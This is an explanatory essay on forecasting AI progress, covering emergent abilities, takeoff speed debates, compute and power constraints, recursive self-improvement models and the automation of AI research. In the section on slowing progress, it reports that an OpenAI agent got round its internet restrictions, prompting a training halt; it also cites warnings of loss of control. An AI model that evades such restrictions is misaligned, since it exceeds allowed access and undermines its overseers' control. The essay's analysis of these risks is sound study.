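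Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability often come from the scoring rule. A rule that requires an exact answer gives no credit to a model that gets four digits out of five right. When the researchers gave partial credit for the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size.

A task of 50 steps shows how this happens. Suppose that every step must be right and that errors are independent:

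| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |

Accuracy per step rises by three points with each row, but anyone who needs the whole task done would see a new ability appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain many of the reported jumps, but a smoother measure only helps with forecasting if somebody finds it before the jump. Nanda and colleagues could see gradual progress in their small network before its test accuracy jumped, but only with measures they designed after working out how the network did addition. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large model plans a research project.

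The same arithmetic explains how time horizons can grow so quickly. With 90 percent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 7 steps. At 99 percent, that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent to 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times longer. If errors disappeared, the horizon would be infinite, but Ord points out that this would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might be far more capable.

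### Gradual or sudden takeoff

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated this question with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a gradual takeoff. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. He reasoned that people looking for profit would usually have already found any much better method within easy reach. The test he proposed for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this gradual scenario is very fast, since doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

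Yudkowsky expected progress to be more abrupt. He thought a small improvement in a mind can have enormous effects. Only humans built a technological civilisation, even though their brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains. He also thought AI would be much better than people at AI research, which would lead to rapid self-improvement.

Language models have so far followed Christiano's pattern of gradual progress, with many commercially useful stages. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose argument is mainly about what happens once AI systems do most of the research. Christiano is also worried, despite the gradual progress. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

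In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects a sudden jump for a different reason. He thinks superintelligence will come from a new paradigm that works more like the brain. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Training might need only about one consumer graphics card. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which language models close the same gap after millions of person-years of research, much of it done by AI systems.

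Byrnes argues that language models become useful early because they imitate people. A system that had to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, would be useless for most of its development. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would already have solved most of the problems on the way to superintelligence. More training, faster hardware and making copies of the system would then be enough to reach superintelligence, so his argument doesn't require the system to improve itself.

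Christiano's side could answer that developers would use speed and copying earlier, to make up for a system's weaknesses, and so spread the rise over a longer period. Byrnes replies that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that lets a system impress people but holds it back through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be. His failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because bottlenecks in deep learning have often surprised the people working on it. For example, small rounding errors lowered the maximum performance of one of the reinforcement-learning recipes that Khatri and colleagues tested.

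Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. His example of a problem that might have an elegant undiscovered solution was the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude has since helped to prove. This makes it less likely that language models will play only a minor part in finding the next paradigm. But it is little evidence of how quickly that paradigm would improve once found, and his estimate of the compute the paradigm would need rests on opinions about the brain that nobody has been able to test.

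### Compute, money and power

The steady rise in capability has depended on inputs that can't keep growing so fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the search for new methods as well as limit the size of models.

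Money may run short first. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual American GDP. Revenue from AI would have to grow enormously to pay for this. Better models bring in more revenue, which developers can spend on more chips, creating a second feedback loop besides the one through research.

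Electricity is another constraint. In Epoch AI's data for September 2026, the largest operational AI data centre was Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled in capacity every year, it would need about 30 such reactors after five years. Developers could spread a training run over several sites, but they would still have to find the power. They can't make up for a shortage by training for much longer either. Training runs can already take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that runs will stop getting longer by around 2027.

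Slower growth in inputs wouldn't stop progress at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, which would fall to 4.5-fold if spending stopped growing. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the index would then gain about 9 points a year instead of 15. It gained roughly 9 a year on average between GPT-4 and o1. Progress would slow further if new methods also depend on growing compute, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

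Developers and governments can also slow progress deliberately. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, Axios reported, and in September it halted training of its most capable models after one of its agents got round its internet restrictions. At 15 points a year, a two-week halt by every developer would reduce the index's rise by about 0.6 points, so only a much longer or broader pause would show up in the trend. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to verify that rivals comply.

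### When AI does the research

The main reason to expect progress to speed up is that AI systems can do AI research. Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that full automation of this research within a few years should be taken seriously, and that it could compress years of progress into months. They focus on software because a better model can join the research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. Their basic equation is

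dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research effort. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster. λ describes how much extra effort helps, given that researchers may duplicate each other's work.

If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and whether it rises or falls depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last.

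The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The first row uses the average of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, and the other rows use invented values.

| λ and β | r | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% of the one before | 17 months |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | the same | 41 months |
| 0.7 and 1 | 0.7 | 123% of the one before | 107 months |

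In the first case, progress after 17 months would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The evidence doesn't yet show which row applies. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90 percent intervals extend well below 1, one down to 0.38. Tadepalli found that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient with each doubling of past research, which corresponds to an r of about 1.07, barely above the threshold. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly. If some of the gains attributed to research depended on larger computers, r would be lower in a loop that ran on software alone. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true value could be higher.

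The equation also ignores the compute needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. They consider this unsettled, because researchers may learn to predict large-scale results from small tests. The transformer is a reason to doubt that they will, since small tests would have understated its value.

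AI researchers might be plentiful. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error, assuming that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Research wouldn't necessarily go thousands of times faster, though, because many of these researchers would be waiting for the same chips or for each other's results.

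In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to the idea of sustained acceleration. He criticises predictions such as Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He says a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad adds that most kinds of research get harder as they progress.

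Thorstad is right that a few years of rapid growth can't establish a thousandfold rise in intelligence. The equation already accounts for his point that research gets harder, through β, so that point alone doesn't show that r is below 1. Much less growth than he has in mind could still matter a great deal. If progress ran ten times faster for one year before levelling off, people would have to deal with a decade's worth of new capabilities in that year.

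### How fast the loop can turn

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each round of research takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. It might be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a better pretraining run, or decades for a new chip-printing technology.

Capability could become infinite by some date only if AI systems completed infinitely many rounds before then. The rounds would have to get shorter quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would all be over within 4 years. If the rounds shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and capability would not become infinite by any date, however much the system gained in each round.

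In practice, rounds probably have a minimum length. Suppose each round doubles capability and takes at least three months. The halving would stop after 3.75 years, and capability would then grow at a steady exponential rate of 16-fold a year. Ord thinks progress could plausibly pass through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI systems take over the work, faster exponential growth at machine speed, and a levelling-off.

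His analysis also implies that current measurements of r are only modest evidence for an explosion (if r is above 1) or against one (if r is below 1), because whether growth runs away depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

### How strong the loop is so far

Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, with no growth in human staff or compute, progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point on Epoch's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From the gains AI engineers report, they estimate the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The feedback from AI to AI research is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

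At 15 points a year, even a 9 percent gain in research productivity per point would compound to a 3.6-fold gain annually. The index's growth has hardly sped up in that time, so either engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, or most of the gain has gone into keeping up the pace as research gets harder. Both explanations would make a rapid intelligence explosion less likely.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He uses the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 15 percent is only 1.7 times 9 percent. He also sees no sign of acceleration in the data. Neither his estimate nor the earlier one can be very precise while companies keep most of the relevant figures private. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI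 systems for research.

They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose AI systems can improve the processes behind only half the cost of a training run. Even if they cut that half to nothing, the run would only become twice as efficient, and progress would then stall until they learned to improve the rest. AI systems may do best where results are quick to check, such as making existing models run faster, and worst at designing new architectures. The loop could also improve the skills needed for AI research much faster than those needed in the wider economy.

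The companies' own measures of automation have risen quickly. Anthropic says that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took it four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

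If a project's tasks have to follow one another and AI does 26 percent of the work instantly, the project finishes only 1.35 times as fast. At 80 percent it would finish 5 times as fast, and at 99 percent 100 times. Steady progress in automation could therefore have little effect for a long time and then a very large one, unless the last few percent turn out to be the hardest. So far the effect seems small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

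Outside tests show a similar split between work that is easy to score and work that isn't. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training. Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 44.7 percent in August 2026. The best system combined Claude Opus 5 with special software. Opus 5 alone scored 34.1 percent, so part of the gain came from the software.

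Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Chan and colleagues point to another system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. These results suggest that judging what is worth finding out is harder to automate than running the experiments. But two failures and one modest success can't settle how good AI systems are at research, and newer models may do better.

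### The spread of forecasts

Forecasts of when this will happen range over decades. Clark told an interviewer in May 2026 that there was about a 30 percent chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2027, and roughly a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, but its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

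Some forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Less than a year later, the group published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

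Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. The median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between methods as real evidence, but the methods aren't fully independent, because forecasters read the same news and each other's work. Rewording a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, and there are no resolved AGI forecasts to show which methods work. Even people at the same organisation with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions.
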